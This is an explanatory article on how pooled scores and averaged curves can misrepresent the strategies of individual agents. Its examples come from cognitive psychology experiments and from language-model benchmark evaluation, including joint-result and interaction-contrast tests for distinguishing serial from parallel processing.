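# How Pooled Scores Can Mislead About the Strategy Behind Them

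## What a pooled score can and cannot say about strategy

A pooled score is a single number or curve that combines many separate responses. Examples include a school's pass rate, the average recall of fifty volunteers in a memory experiment, and the percentage of test questions that a language model answers correctly. Researchers pool responses because averages are less noisy than single responses. But an average can show a pattern that is absent from every response in it. If half a class arrives at eight and the other half at ten, the average arrival time is nine, although nobody arrived then. An aggregation artefact is a pattern that comes from the pooling and does not describe the people, questions or attempts that were pooled.

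Such artefacts do the most harm when a researcher takes a pooled score as evidence of strategy, the procedure an agent (a person, an animal or a computer model) uses to reach its answers. When learners each hold one idea at a time, their average can look as if they weighed many ideas at once, and the reverse happens too. Psychologists have argued about the problem since at least the 1950s.

### How often, how, and whether everyone does it the same way

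A pooled score of 70% shows how often the agents succeeded, but not how they did it or whether they all used the same method. These questions are easy to confuse because a theory about method usually predicts a pattern of scores. When the scores match that pattern, the theory seems to be correct and to describe every agent.

Children's addition is a good example. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler recounts how psychologists had accepted the "min model" for about 15 years. According to this model, first and second graders add by starting at the larger number and counting up by the smaller one. For 3+6, the child starts at six and counts seven, eight, nine. The model predicts that solution times rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America found this pattern for both groups and individual children. In a 1987 study, Siegler measured the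 times again and also asked the children how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times fell on the usual straight line, but the children reported five different methods. Most children used at least three, and they reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

Solution times support children's reports of which strategy they used. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the pooled data. On trials where they reported any other strategy, it never reached 40%. Still, the reports are not the firmest evidence, because in a later study with Eric Jenkins, Siegler found that some children claimed to have counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

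Such differences between the things a researcher pools, whether in strategy, ability or difficulty, are called heterogeneity. Much of the heterogeneity in Siegler's data was within individual children, so looking at children one by one had not exposed it.

### One at a time, or several at once

The most important difference in strategy here is between sequential and parallel processing. An agent with a sequential strategy, which psychologists also call "serial", handles one item, hypothesis or reasoning path at a time, while an agent with a parallel strategy handles several during the same period. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, adds that a standard serial system begins work on the next object only when work on the previous one is complete, and that the objects in a parallel system need not all finish together. Neither strategy is defined by its speed or accuracy, and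 each kind of system can mimic the other's average response times.

Both definitions also concern what goes on inside one agent. An experimenter can launch a hundred runs of a language model at once, where a run is one attempt at one item and an item is one question, problem or task. The hundred answers may contain a dozen different approaches and so look like a broad search, even if each run followed only one approach. Similarly, candidates sitting an exam at the same time are, as a group, working on every question at any moment, though each is working on only one. Showing that a candidate or a model considers several possibilities at once requires evidence from within a single attempt.

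### One average, many mixtures

The arithmetic behind all this is short. Suppose a population consists of groups that behave differently, which makes it a mixture. Group 1 forms a share *w*₁ of the population and succeeds at rate *p*₁, group 2 forms a share *w*₂ and succeeds at rate *p*₂, and so on, with the shares adding up to one. The pooled success rate is then the weighted average of the groups' rates:

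*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … 

Anyone who knows the shares and the rates can compute *P*, but *P* alone is not enough to recover them, because a single equation cannot determine several unknowns.

A model that scores 50% on a test of 100 questions might have an independent 50% chance of getting each question right on every attempt, or it might always solve the same 50 questions and never solve the others. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but repeated attempts do. If each model took the test twice, the first would get about 25 questions right both times, while the second would get the same 50 right both times. With enough attempts, the first model would eventually solve every question, but the second would never solve more than its 50. Many mixes of easy, hopeless and uncertain questions could also average 50%.

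A researcher who knew which of these blends was the true one would still not know the strategy. A model that always solves the same 50 questions may have memorised them or may have a sound method that covers half the syllabus. Repeating the test would show how often the model solves each question, but not what procedure it uses.

Siegler's straight line follows from the same identity. Suppose for simplicity that children count up from the larger number on 36% of trials, taking *a* + *bm* seconds when the smaller number is *m*, and that on the remaining trials they use methods whose time, *c*, does not depend on *m*. The average time is then 0.36(*a* + *bm*) + 0.64*c*, which is still a straight line in *m* but with a gentler slope. The real alternatives fit this assumption less neatly, but the calculation shows how a minority strategy can produce the whole pattern in an average.

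Unequal shares can even reverse a comparison. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* describes a famous case from the University of California at Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. The apparent bias disappeared when each department was examined separately. One department admitted 62% of its male applicants and 82% of its female applicants, and another admitted 63% and 68%. These two departments were comparatively easy to enter, and they drew 1,385 men but only 133 women. Most women applied to more competitive departments. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In terms of the identity, men and women had similar rates *p* within departments but very different weights *w*. Two language models that answer the same questions have the same weights, so this reversal cannot occur. It can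 occur if models choose which tasks to attempt, or if an evaluator drops the runs that crashed.

### Estes on averaged learning curves

So far the pooled result has mostly been one number. A curve looks more informative because its shape seems to reflect a process. In 1956, the psychologist William Estes worked out when that inference from shape to process is justified.

*Combining Information from Multiple Participants* reports his rule about the formula for an individual's curve. Averaging preserves the form of the curve if each parameter (a number that may differ from person to person) either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable, such as the number of practice trials *x*. A logarithmic curve, *y* = *a* log *x*, meets this condition. If people differ in *a*, the group average is the mean of their *a*'s times log *x*, which is also logarithmic.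 A quadratic, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², keeps its form for the same reason. In both cases, the averaged curve is that of a person with average parameters.

The exponential curve *y* = *a* + *b*e^(−*cx*) fails, because *c* sits up in the exponent. Imagine two learners whose errors decay exponentially, one with *c* = 1 and the other with *c* = 0.1. The fast learner sheds 63% of the remaining errors on every trial and the slow one about 10%, and neither percentage ever changes. Their average, however, falls by 36% on the first trial and by less than 10% on the eleventh. By then the fast learner has no errors left to lose and the average simply tracks the slow one. Read as the record of a single mind, the averaged curve shows learning that loses momentum with practice, which happened to neither learner. (Had they differed only in *a* and *b*, the exponential form would have survived.)

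This distortion seems to have misled psychologists, who for years held that practice follows a power law, a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out more slowly than any exponential. Heathcote and colleagues reanalysed 40 data sets from 475 people in 24 experiments on learning a skill. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* summarises their results: the exponential described individuals better in more than 80% of cases, and averaging had biased the comparison towards the power law. The forgetting study found much the same in its own data on the sense of balance. The power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's when each person was fitted separately, but the two errors were nearly equal when the functions were fitted to all 921 data points at once.

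Averaging can also make sudden jumps look like gradual learning. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners sorting objects into two categories over 100 blocks of six trials. Each simulated learner guessed at around 50% correct until a single moment of insight and was close to perfect from then on. The learners differed only in when that moment came, which was block 50 on average, with a wide spread. Their average score rose gradually from beginning to end. The mixture identity explains why, since at any block some learners have found the rule and the rest have not, so the average is roughly 50% plus half the share who have found it. The slope of such a curve depends on how spread out the discoveries were in time and does not show how fast anyone learned.

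Simulated learners show only that this can happen, so Smith and Ell aligned real participants' data by the block at which each person reached a steady 83% correct, using a technique that the psychologist Hayes had introduced for this purpose. In two experiments, accuracy jumped at that block from about 55% to about 96%. This alignment somewhat exaggerates any jump, because good blocks just before that point would have been counted as part of the steady success. Smith and Ell found by simulation that the exaggeration was negligible at these levels of accuracy.

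Estes did not conclude that researchers should stop averaging, because his rule runs from the individual to the group. Someone with a definite hypothesis about individual curves can work out what the average should look like, and a different observed average is evidence against the hypothesis. The reverse inference, from an average to the individuals behind it, fails. Smith and Ell put his warning more harshly, saying that an infinite variety of individual curves could lie behind any mean curve, so averaged data generally cannot settle the form of individual learning. The two readings differ in emphasis but are compatible, since an average can refute a stated hypothesis and still be no help in discovering one.

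Fitting a model to one person's data also carries a risk, because those data are noisy and the model may fit the noise. Nearly fifty years after Estes's first paper, Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, compared the risks of relying on individual fits with those of relying on averaged ones, and treated the choice as a trade-off. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, firmly favour analysing individuals, and prefer to reduce the noise by collecting very many observations from a few people. They point out that Ebbinghaus arrived at his law of forgetting by testing only himself.

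That advice is sound but limited, because a single person's curve may itself be pooled. Sikström, cited in the forgetting study, proposed that one memory rests on several traces, each fading exponentially at its own rate. If so, the person's forgetting would follow a power curve, and testing people individually would not remove the averaging.

### What gets pooled in the evaluation of AI

Scores for language models can be pooled over more things than scores for people, because an evaluator can copy, rerun and retrain a model. The most familiar method is to pool over items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes ordinary accuracy as the result of three choices: use every item in the benchmark (a standard set of test questions), mark each right or wrong, and take the mean. That mean hides which items a model fails. The BenchHub evaluation (2025), in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*,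 compared models across categories of question and found that those with similar overall accuracy can have quite different profiles. If a test has equal numbers of law and physics questions, a model that scores 80% in law and 40% in physics gets the same overall score as one that scores 40% in law and 80% in physics. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used five families of models to measure how evenly performance spreads over the subject areas of 19 benchmarks, and found large differences between benchmarks. Where the spread is uneven, the overall score is more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model is. These findings concern ability by topic, but the same mean could just as easily hide a difference in strategy.

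Outsiders often cannot undo this pooling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models and benchmarks on a common scale, uses average scores because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. It acknowledges that if one benchmark were arbitrarily split into two of similar difficulty, its questions would count double in the analysis, even though no model's answers had changed. The weights *w* in such an analysis therefore depend partly on how the questions happen to be divided into benchmarks.

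Evaluators also pool scores over prompts, the different wordings of the same task. The mean hides a model's ability to do the task if the model responds to only one wording. Using the best prompt's score instead inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores beats their mean even when the prompts are equally good. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compared 672 pairs of evaluation setups that differed only in whether they used the mean or the maximum. By the end of training, the maximum was higher by 5.3 percentage points of accuracy. But it was already 3.0 points higher at the first saved copy of the model, after 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, which suggests that much of the later advantage is also due to chance.

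Pooling over runs hides whether a model does the same thing each time. A 50% success rate on one item may come from a single unreliable method, or from a good method and a bad one that the model uses equally often. Pooling over time steps, whether the steps of a long task or the stages of training, blurs when behaviour changes. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a moving average of data from a learning experiment with 20 subjects ran straight across the breaks between sessions, which produced a smooth S-shaped curve and masked the breaks' effect on performance.

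Researchers sometimes train a model several times, changing only the random starting point, and average the runs. If each run acquires a skill abruptly but at a different time, the average will rise as gradually as it did for Smith and Ell's simulated learners. An average over different models can also hide a split between models that solve a task in different ways, or a trend that comes from only a few of them.

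A published score often pools over several of these at once, such as over runs within each item and then over items. Breaking the score down by item still leaves the runs within each item pooled, much as testing children one at a time had not ruled out the min model.

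## A constructed case: two questions, one answered at a time

Suppose an examiner shows an agent two questions at once, each with two possible answers, and the agent has time to work on only one. It picks one by tossing a fair coin, always answers that one correctly, and guesses the other. Over many trials, it works on each question half the time and guesses the other half, so its success rate on each is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. An examiner who saw only these two figures could reasonably conclude that the agent had divided its attention and learned something about both questions, even though it worked on only one in each trial.

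The two 75% figures are marginal results, the success rates on each question taken separately. Joint results record how both answers turned out on the same trial, and here they reveal the agent's strategy. The agent always correctly answers the question it attends to, and its guess on the other is right half the time. It therefore gets both right on 50% of trials and never gets both wrong. A second agent, which works on both questions every time and has an independent 75% chance on each, gets both right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of trials and both wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%.

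| Result of a trial | Attends to one, guesses the other | Answers each independently at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 56.25% |
| Only the first right | 25% | 18.75% |
| Only the second right | 25% | 18.75% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 6.25% |

Real agents also make mistakes on questions they attend to, so the bottom row will rarely be empty. A more general measure is the covariance, which for right-or-wrong answers is the rate of getting both right minus the product of the two success rates. It is zero for the independent agent and 0.50 − 0.5625 = −0.0625 for the switching agent. The negative value means that success on one question tends to go with failure on the other.

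Now suppose that nobody switches. Half the subjects always attend to the first question and guess the second, and the other half do the reverse. The pooled success rates are again 75% on both questions, and the pooled joint results match the first column of the table in every row. An examiner can therefore detect a mixture from the joint results, but can't tell whether individuals switch between questions or different people have different fixed preferences. The examiner has to score each person separately to find out. A switcher gets 75% on both questions, while a person with a fixed preference gets 100% on one and 50% on the other.

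Differences in expertise can produce the same table. If one question is about law and the other about physics, and half the candidates are lawyers and half are physicists, the table can appear even though everyone worked hard on both questions. A negative covariance is evidence of switching only if it appears within one person's scores on comparable questions.

Logie (2023) argues in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* that averaging over people who used different strategies may also have contributed to some long-running disputes in his own field. Working memory is the ability to keep a small amount of information available for current use. Psychologists often study it with dual-task experiments, in which people do two tasks both separately and together. If people do worse when they combine the tasks, researchers usually infer that both tasks draw on the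 same mental system. In the 1970s, Baddeley and Hitch found that remembering six letters or digits impaired reasoning, but remembering three did not. The reasoning task also reduced recall of the six. An average loss of this kind could mean that everyone lost a little on both tasks, or that some people sacrificed reasoning and others sacrificed recall.

### How mixed difficulty hides the switching

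The constructed agent is an extreme case, since it knows everything about one question and nothing about the other. More generally, let *a* be its accuracy on the question it attends to and *u* its accuracy on the other one. If it still chooses by a fair coin, and the two answers are independent once it has chosen, then it gets both right with probability *au* and each one right with probability (*a* + *u*)/2. The covariance is

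*au* − ((*a* + *u*)/2)² = −((*a* − *u*)/2)².

Setting *a* = 1 and *u* = 0.5 gives −0.0625, as before. Because the formula squares the gap between *a* and *u*, the evidence of switching weakens quickly as the gap narrows. An agent with *a* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.7 has a covariance of only −0.01. By a rough calculation, the original agent needs about 36 trials for its covariance to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of chance fluctuations), while the second agent needs about 1,000.

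The agent may also favour one question. If it attends to the first on a share *q* of trials, the covariance becomes −*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *u*)². This is zero when *q* is 0 or 1, so joint results cannot be used to detect an agent that always attends to the same question.

A larger problem arises when the trials differ in difficulty. Suppose half the trials present two easy questions, with *a* = 1.0 and *u* = 0.8, and half present two hard ones, with *a* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.4. (These questions need more than two options, since 40% on a two-choice question would be worse than guessing.) The agent switches on every trial. On easy pairs it gets each question right 90% of the time and both right 80% of the time, so the covariance is 0.80 − 0.81 = −0.01. On hard pairs it gets each right 50% of the time and both right 24% of the time, so the covariance is again 0.24 − 0.25 = −0.01. In the pooled data,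 it gets each question right 70% of the time and both right 52% of the time. The covariance is now 0.52 − 0.49 = +0.03, so the agent appears more likely to get one question right when it gets the other right.

The law of total covariance explains the change of sign. Let *X* be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let *Y* do the same for the second, and let *T* be the type of trial. Writing E for an average, the law is

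Cov(*X*, *Y*) = E[Cov(*X*, *Y* | *T*)] + Cov(E[*X* | *T*], E[*Y* | *T*]).

The equation follows from the definition of covariance. Within each type, the average of *XY* equals the covariance plus the product of the two success rates. Averaging this over types and subtracting the product of the overall success rates gives the two terms on the right.

In the example, the first term is the average covariance within types, −0.01. The second measures whether the success rates on the two questions rise and fall together across types. Both rates are 0.2 above the overall rate of 0.7 on easy pairs and 0.2 below it on hard pairs, so this term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The sum is +0.03.

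The formula for switching comes from the same law, with *T* now the question the agent attends to. Once *T* is fixed, the answers are independent, so the first term is zero. In the second term, one success rate is always (*a* − *u*)/2 above average and the other is the same distance below. Switching moves the two rates in opposite directions, while shared difficulty moves them in the same direction. The pooled covariance shows only which effect was stronger.

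An examiner can remove the effect of shared difficulty by pairing questions at random, so that a hard first question is no more likely than an easy one to come with a hard second question. Always pairing an easy question with a hard one, in random order, would overcorrect. If the success rates are 90% and 50%, an agent that answers the two questions independently would then show a covariance of −0.04, which looks like switching. Random pairing doesn't remove the effect of alertness, because a tired person can find both questions on a trial harder.

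### Searching for two targets

Psychologists have used joint results in this way since at least the 1970s. Sperling and Dosher (1986), in *Strategy and Optimization in Human Information Processing*, illustrate this with two courses that meet at the same time. One student tosses a coin each day to decide which class to attend. Another spends half an hour in one class and then goes to the other. Both end up knowing half of each course. If each instructor sets one question on each day's material, the first student always answers exactly one of the day's two questions. The second student is equally likely to answer both, neither, or either one alone.

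This example also shows the limit of the test, because the second student was never in two classrooms at once. Independent answers show only that the student spent some of the hour on each course, which is possible by attending one and then the other. Sperling and Dosher add that if an agent can switch several times within a trial, its results can't in practice be distinguished from those of an agent that shares its attention throughout.

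They applied the test to an experiment that Sperling and Melchner published in 1978. Observers watched arrays of characters flash by at four arrays per second. One array contained two numerals among its letters, one in the outer ring of 16 large characters and the other among four small characters in the centre. The observers had to report the identity and location of both numerals and their confidence in each answer. In each block of trials, they were told to give 90% of their attention to the centre, 90% to the outside, or equal attention to both.

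As accuracy on one target rose, accuracy on the other fell by almost the same amount, so the averages for the three instructions lay close to a straight line. By the mixture identity, an observer who switched between two extreme strategies would produce such a line, because changing the share of trials on which each strategy is used moves the average along the line between the extremes. Kinchla, Solis-Macias and Hoffman (1983), in *Attending to different levels of structure in a visual image*, showed observers large letters composed of smaller ones and found a similar trade-off. Their data were consistent with a switching model, in which an observer picks one of two attentional strategies on viewing each pattern. But the averages of an observer who shares attention between the targets can also fall on a straight line, so Sperling and Dosher turned to the joint results.

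Sperling and Melchner tested three pairs of tasks. Under equal attention, observers searching for a large and a small numeral reached 66% of the accuracy they had on each task alone. They reached only 54% when searching for a numeral among letters and a letter among numerals, close to the 50% they would have reached by doing one task per trial and ignoring the other. For both pairs, the joint results ruled out even sharing of attention on every trial. In the third pair, the inner numeral was the same size as the outer one but partly obscured by a squiggle, and observers reached 82%. For this pair, the two explanations predicted nearly the same table, so the data could not be used to distinguish them.

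The joint results did not rule out switching for any observer or any pair of tasks. That does not confirm switching, and all the results leaned somewhat towards sharing. Sperling and Dosher themselves thought that observers switched between strategies that each favoured one target without ignoring the other.

### Recognising two words at once

An observer with enough time can behave like the student who walks between classrooms. White, Palmer and Boynton (2019), in *Visual word recognition*, tried to prevent this by limiting the time. They flashed two words for 17 milliseconds, one above and one below the point where the person was looking, and then covered both with meaningless patterns. They adjusted the delay before the patterns so that each person would be right about 80% of the time when judging only one word. The average delay was between 15 and 61 milliseconds, depending on the experiment.

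In one experiment, ten people judged whether each word named a living thing. White and colleagues scored accuracy from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, corrected for bias towards one answer. With one type of covering pattern, people scored 0.88 when judging one word and 0.69 when judging both. Someone who processed one word normally and guessed the other would score (0.88 + 0.50)/2, which is also 0.69. When another group of ten judged whether the letters were coloured or grey, the score fell only from 0.82 for one word to 0.76 for both, well above the 0.66 that the same calculation gives.

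These are still marginal results, and White and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel process could produce the same low scores if dividing attention made it work very badly. But such a process would not by itself make people less accurate on one word when they were right about the other. In their data, accuracy on a word was 0.08 lower when the answer about the other word was right than when it was wrong. In a third experiment, in which people had to tell real words from invented ones, the difference was 0.06. For colour there was almost no difference. Their 2018 study had found a positive link between the two colour judgements, which shared difficulty or changing alertness would tend to produce.

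The size of the effect is also plausible. With *a* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5, the formulas above predict that accuracy on one word will be about 10 percentage points lower when the other answer is right. White and colleagues used a scale that is not quite percentage correct, so the match is only approximate. Shared difficulty might have hidden part of the effect in the experiment with invented words, because the two letter strings on a trial always had the same length. But White and colleagues also analysed short common words and long rare ones separately, and both sets roughly followed the predictions for someone who processes one word per trial.

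White and colleagues acknowledge that people would also produce a negative link if they processed both words in parallel but favoured one word on some trials and the other on the rest. They calculate, however, that the division would have to be so uneven that people almost completely ignored one word, which would differ little from switching. A more serious limit is that the result applies to words that people have only a few hundredths of a second to process. When the delay was 400 milliseconds, people scored 0.95 on the living-or-not task even with two words to judge, which they could have managed by reading one after the other.

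Campbell, Oppenheimer and White (2024), in *Severe processing capacity limits for sub-lexical features of letter strings*, repeated the test with letter strings that were not words. People had to detect a vowel in one experiment and decide whether the string was pronounceable in the other. When the other answer was right, accuracy was 0.040 lower in the first experiment and 0.044 lower in the second, although the second difference just missed statistical significance. Campbell and colleagues estimated from the scores for the upper and lower strings that people had processed the upper string on 74% of trials in the first experiment and 66% in the second. A 74–26 split makes *q*(1 − *q*) about a quarter smaller than an even split would, so this preference alone would have weakened the negative link.

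Campbell and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy from one string to two the more powerful evidence, because the predicted drop is large and the predicted negative link is small. They are right about statistical power, but the drop alone cannot rule out a parallel process that performs very poorly with two strings, so the weaker joint evidence is still needed.

### Language models that do sums while reading

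In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) adapted the dual-task method to seven language models, all released in 2024 or 2025. They alternated the words of a sentence with the numbers and symbols of arithmetic problems, so that a sentence might begin "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". Each model had to solve the problems and then answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail. For comparison, each model also read sentences without arithmetic, and sentences with arithmetic that it had to ignore. The second comparison separates the effect of doing the sums from the effect of reading a jumbled text.

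Half the sentences were implausible, like the one in which the cocktail blends the bartender. A reader who relies on grammar will understand them correctly, but one who relies on what usually happens in the world will tend to reverse the roles. People make this mistake more often under mental load, so Emura and Sugawara asked whether doing arithmetic would widen the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences.

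It did for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini in four of the six sentence constructions they analysed. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3, accuracy generally fell when the text contained arithmetic, whether or not the model had to solve it. In a small human version, the gap was 6.4 percentage points with arithmetic to solve, 3.5 with arithmetic to ignore and 2.5 with none. Only 14 of the 33 people recruited passed the screening, and Emura and Sugawara did not test these differences statistically.

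They describe the change in the three models as a shift in strategy towards plausibility. But o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accurate in every condition, so they still got the grammar right on nearly every trial, whatever caused their few extra errors. A slightly wider average gap is better evidence of occasional lapses than of a new way of reading.

The published measures cannot show whether a model shared its capacity between the sums and the sentence or switched between them. Emura and Sugawara report arithmetic accuracy and comprehension accuracy separately, and they removed every trial with a wrong arithmetic answer before analysing comprehension. This suited their purpose, because it stopped a model from getting credit for reading well while skipping the sums, but it also removed half of the joint table. The remaining trials show how often a model understood the sentence when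 its arithmetic was right, but the test also requires that figure for trials when its arithmetic was wrong. They have released their data, so someone could fill in the missing half if the release includes the discarded trials.

Even a complete table might not reveal switching. The prompt's instructions were to prioritise the arithmetic and write out its answers first. A model that always followed them would have *q* = 1 and zero covariance, however badly its reading suffered. Sperling and Melchner avoided this problem by varying their instructions about which target to favour. The models could also see the whole text while they answered, so they could do the sums and then return to the sentence, much as White's readers could take two words in turn when the delay was long.

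The sums also varied in difficulty, from adding two one-digit numbers to adding three 30-digit numbers. GPT-4o got 99% of the easiest kind right but only 77% of the sums with two 30-digit numbers. The three models that showed the shift also misread implausible sentences most often when the numbers had 30 digits. Pooling all the sums would therefore raise the covariance, as in the example of easy and hard pairs, and could hide a model's switching. Analysing each kind of sum separately would remove this effect, but most of the models would still have just one answer to each item, because Emura and Sugawara used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. To look for switching within an item, they would have to let the answers vary and run each item many times.

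## Memory and visual search: averaged and individual response times

Joint results are informative only if the agent makes mistakes, because when every answer is right, every trial falls in the same cell of the table. People who search their memory or a small display for an item rarely make mistakes, so psychologists who want to know how they search usually measure how long they take to answer.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, which Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorised a short list of digits, then saw a test digit and pressed a button to say whether it had been on the list. Their average response time rose in a straight line with list length, by roughly 40 milliseconds per digit. Sternberg concluded that they compared the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time.

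### Straight lines from parallel search

Sternberg's paper led many psychologists to link rising lines with sequential search and flat lines with parallel search. Townsend explains why a rising line is poor evidence of sequential search. If a parallel searcher has unlimited capacity, the average time for each comparison doesn't depend on how many it makes at once. The searcher still slows down as the list grows, because comparison times vary and a "no" answer has to wait for the slowest. If the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 ms, the last comparison finishes after an average of 100 ms with one item, 150 with two, 183 with three and 208 with four, so each extra item adds less time than the one before. Sternberg's line did not flatten in this way, so he could rule out this kind of parallel search.

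He could not rule out a parallel searcher with limited capacity. Such a searcher might do one comparison's worth of work every 40 ms, divided equally among all the digits on the list. With four digits, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, and all four finish together after 160 ms. A sequential searcher who spends 40 ms on each digit also finishes after 160 ms. Both need 200 ms for five digits and 240 ms for six, so plotting time against list length gives the same line for both. In the 1970s, Townsend and Vorberg proved that wide classes of sequential and parallel models are equivalent in this way, including models whose times vary from trial to trial.

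The two searchers would be just as hard to tell apart if each were the only subject, so pooling over people does not cause this problem. A straight rising line shows only that capacity is limited. A flat line is more informative, because a sequential searcher could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in proportion to the length of the list. Townsend complained in 1990 that psychologists still treated rising lines as evidence of sequential search, often because that explanation seemed simpler. He warned that such a convention quickly becomes accepted as fact.

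One of the better methods Townsend describes is to make every item a target, so that finding any one of them is enough. A sequential searcher then succeeds on the first item and takes the same time however many there are. A parallel searcher usually gets faster as the number of items grows, because the quickest of many comparisons tends to finish sooner than the quickest of a few. He judges that experiments with this method mostly support parallel processing. Another method keeps the number of items fixed and changes how long each one takes to process.

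### Two items, each fast or slow

Suppose a person has to check two items against a target. An item that closely resembles the target takes longer to reject than one that does not, so the experimenter can make each item slow (L) or fast (H). The letters stand for low and high salience. This gives four conditions, LL, LH, HL and HH, in which the first letter describes the first item and the second letter the second. The mean interaction contrast combines the average response times in the four conditions:

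MIC = RT(LL) − RT(LH) − RT(HL) + RT(HH).

The mean interaction contrast can also be written as [RT(LL) − RT(LH)] − [RT(HL) − RT(HH)]. The first bracket is the extra time a slow second item adds when the first item is slow, and the second bracket is the extra time it adds when the first item is fast. Systems factorial technology is the wider set of methods based on such designs.

The sign of the contrast can separate strategies if the search is exhaustive, meaning that the person has to check both items before answering. The table gives example times in milliseconds. For the first two strategies, a slow item takes 200 ms and a fast one 100 ms.

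| Strategy | LL | LH | HL | HH | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 400 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Parallel | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Coactive | 300 | 200 | 200 | 150 | +50 |

In a sequential search, the response time is the sum of the two item times, so a slow second item always adds 100 ms and the contrast is zero. In a parallel search, the response time is the longer of the two. A slow second item then adds 100 ms if the first is fast but nothing if the first is also slow, which makes the contrast negative.

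Coactive processing is a form of parallel processing in which evidence from both items goes into a single running total, and the person answers when the total reaches a threshold. In the table, a slow item adds one unit of evidence per millisecond, a fast item adds two, and the threshold is 600 units. Two slow items reach it after 300 ms, a mixed pair after 200 ms and two fast items after 150 ms. Having a slow second item instead of a fast one adds 100 ms when the first item is slow but only 50 ms when the first is fast, so the contrast is positive.

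Comparison times vary in practice, and this variation can make the contrast much smaller without changing its sign. If the parallel searcher's two times are independent and exponentially distributed, with the same averages of 200 and 100 ms, the contrast shrinks from −100 to about −17 ms.

The search must also be exhaustive. As Townsend notes, independent parallel processes give a positive contrast if the person can answer as soon as the first one finishes, and that person would look coactive. Experimenters can avoid this problem by analysing only trials on which the target is absent, because nobody can be sure of a "no" without checking both items.

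Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, lists three further assumptions. The L version of an item must always take longer to process than the H version, each manipulation must affect only its own item, and the two processes must be independent. As a quick check, he recommends confirming that average times are longest for LL, shortest for HH and in between for the mixed pairs. If the order differs, researchers cannot interpret the contrast, but the correct order does not prove the assumptions hold. Suppose a sequential searcher hesitates an extra 20 ms whenever both items resemble the target. The order would still be correct, but the contrast would be +20 ms and the searcher would look coactive.

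### Thirteen people, 26 sets of data

Fific used this design to find out how much averaging over people distorts conclusions about strategy. He reanalysed the target-absent trials from three earlier experiments with 13 participants in all.

In a memory experiment, five people saw two nonsense words, waited either 700 or 2,000 ms, and then saw a target word. Each word's consonants came from one group of similar-sounding letters, either F, S and V or L, M and N. People were slower to reject a memorised word if it came from the same group as the target.

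The other two experiments tested visual search. Four people saw a target and then two strings of one, two or three Cyrillic letters. The fast and slow items differed in whether their letters shared the target's curved or straight features. Another four people did the same task with meaningless patterns. The experiments produced 26 data sets in total, from five people at two delays, four people at three string lengths and four people in one condition.

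Fific called a data set parallel if its contrast was significantly negative, coactive if it was significantly positive, and sequential if it did not differ significantly from zero. He then repeated the analysis with response times averaged over everyone in an experiment. He also ran both analyses with a reduced design that merges the LH and HL conditions.

| Analysis | Sequential | Parallel | Coactive | Unclassified |
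|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each data set, full design | 12 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Averaged within experiments, full design | 0 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Each data set, reduced design | 13 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Averaged within experiments, reduced design | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the full design, averaging changed half of the 26 classifications. The average contrast was +78 ms for letter strings and +36 ms for patterns, so all 16 visual data sets counted as coactive, although only nine were coactive when Fific analysed them individually. The average for the memory experiment was −15 ms, so all ten of its data sets counted as parallel, although six were sequential in the individual analysis.

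### Where the memory average comes from

The table lists, in milliseconds, the ten contrasts that make up that last average and shows how the average could fail to match most of the data sets. Asterisks mark the contrasts that differed significantly from zero.

| Person | 700 ms delay | 2,000 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | +7 |
| 2 | −5 | −21 |
| 3 | −37* | −43* |
| 4 | +15 | −27* |
| 5 | +10 | −36* |

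The ten contrasts add up to −149 ms, which gives the average of about −15 ms. The four significant contrasts account for −143 ms of that total, and the other six nearly cancel out. Person 3 alone accounts for more than half of the total. The mixture identity gives the same average, since 40% of the data sets average about −36 ms, the other 60% average −1 ms, and 0.4 × (−36) + 0.6 × (−1) is −15. A group average depends on the size of people's effects as well as the number of people who show them, so a few large contrasts can determine its sign.

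The verdict on the group also depends on whether the researcher counts trials or people. Fific's test of the average treated about 14,000 trials as if they had all come from one person, and the result was highly significant. Averaging each person's two contrasts first gives −2.5, −13, −40, −6 and −13 ms. The mean is still −15 ms, but its standard error is 6.6 ms, and with only five people it is no longer significant at the 5% level (*p* is about 0.09). Under the rule that no significant interaction means sequential search, the same average would then count as sequential. Thousands of trials can establish the average for these five people quite precisely, but they are much weaker evidence about people in general.

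### Ghost strategies

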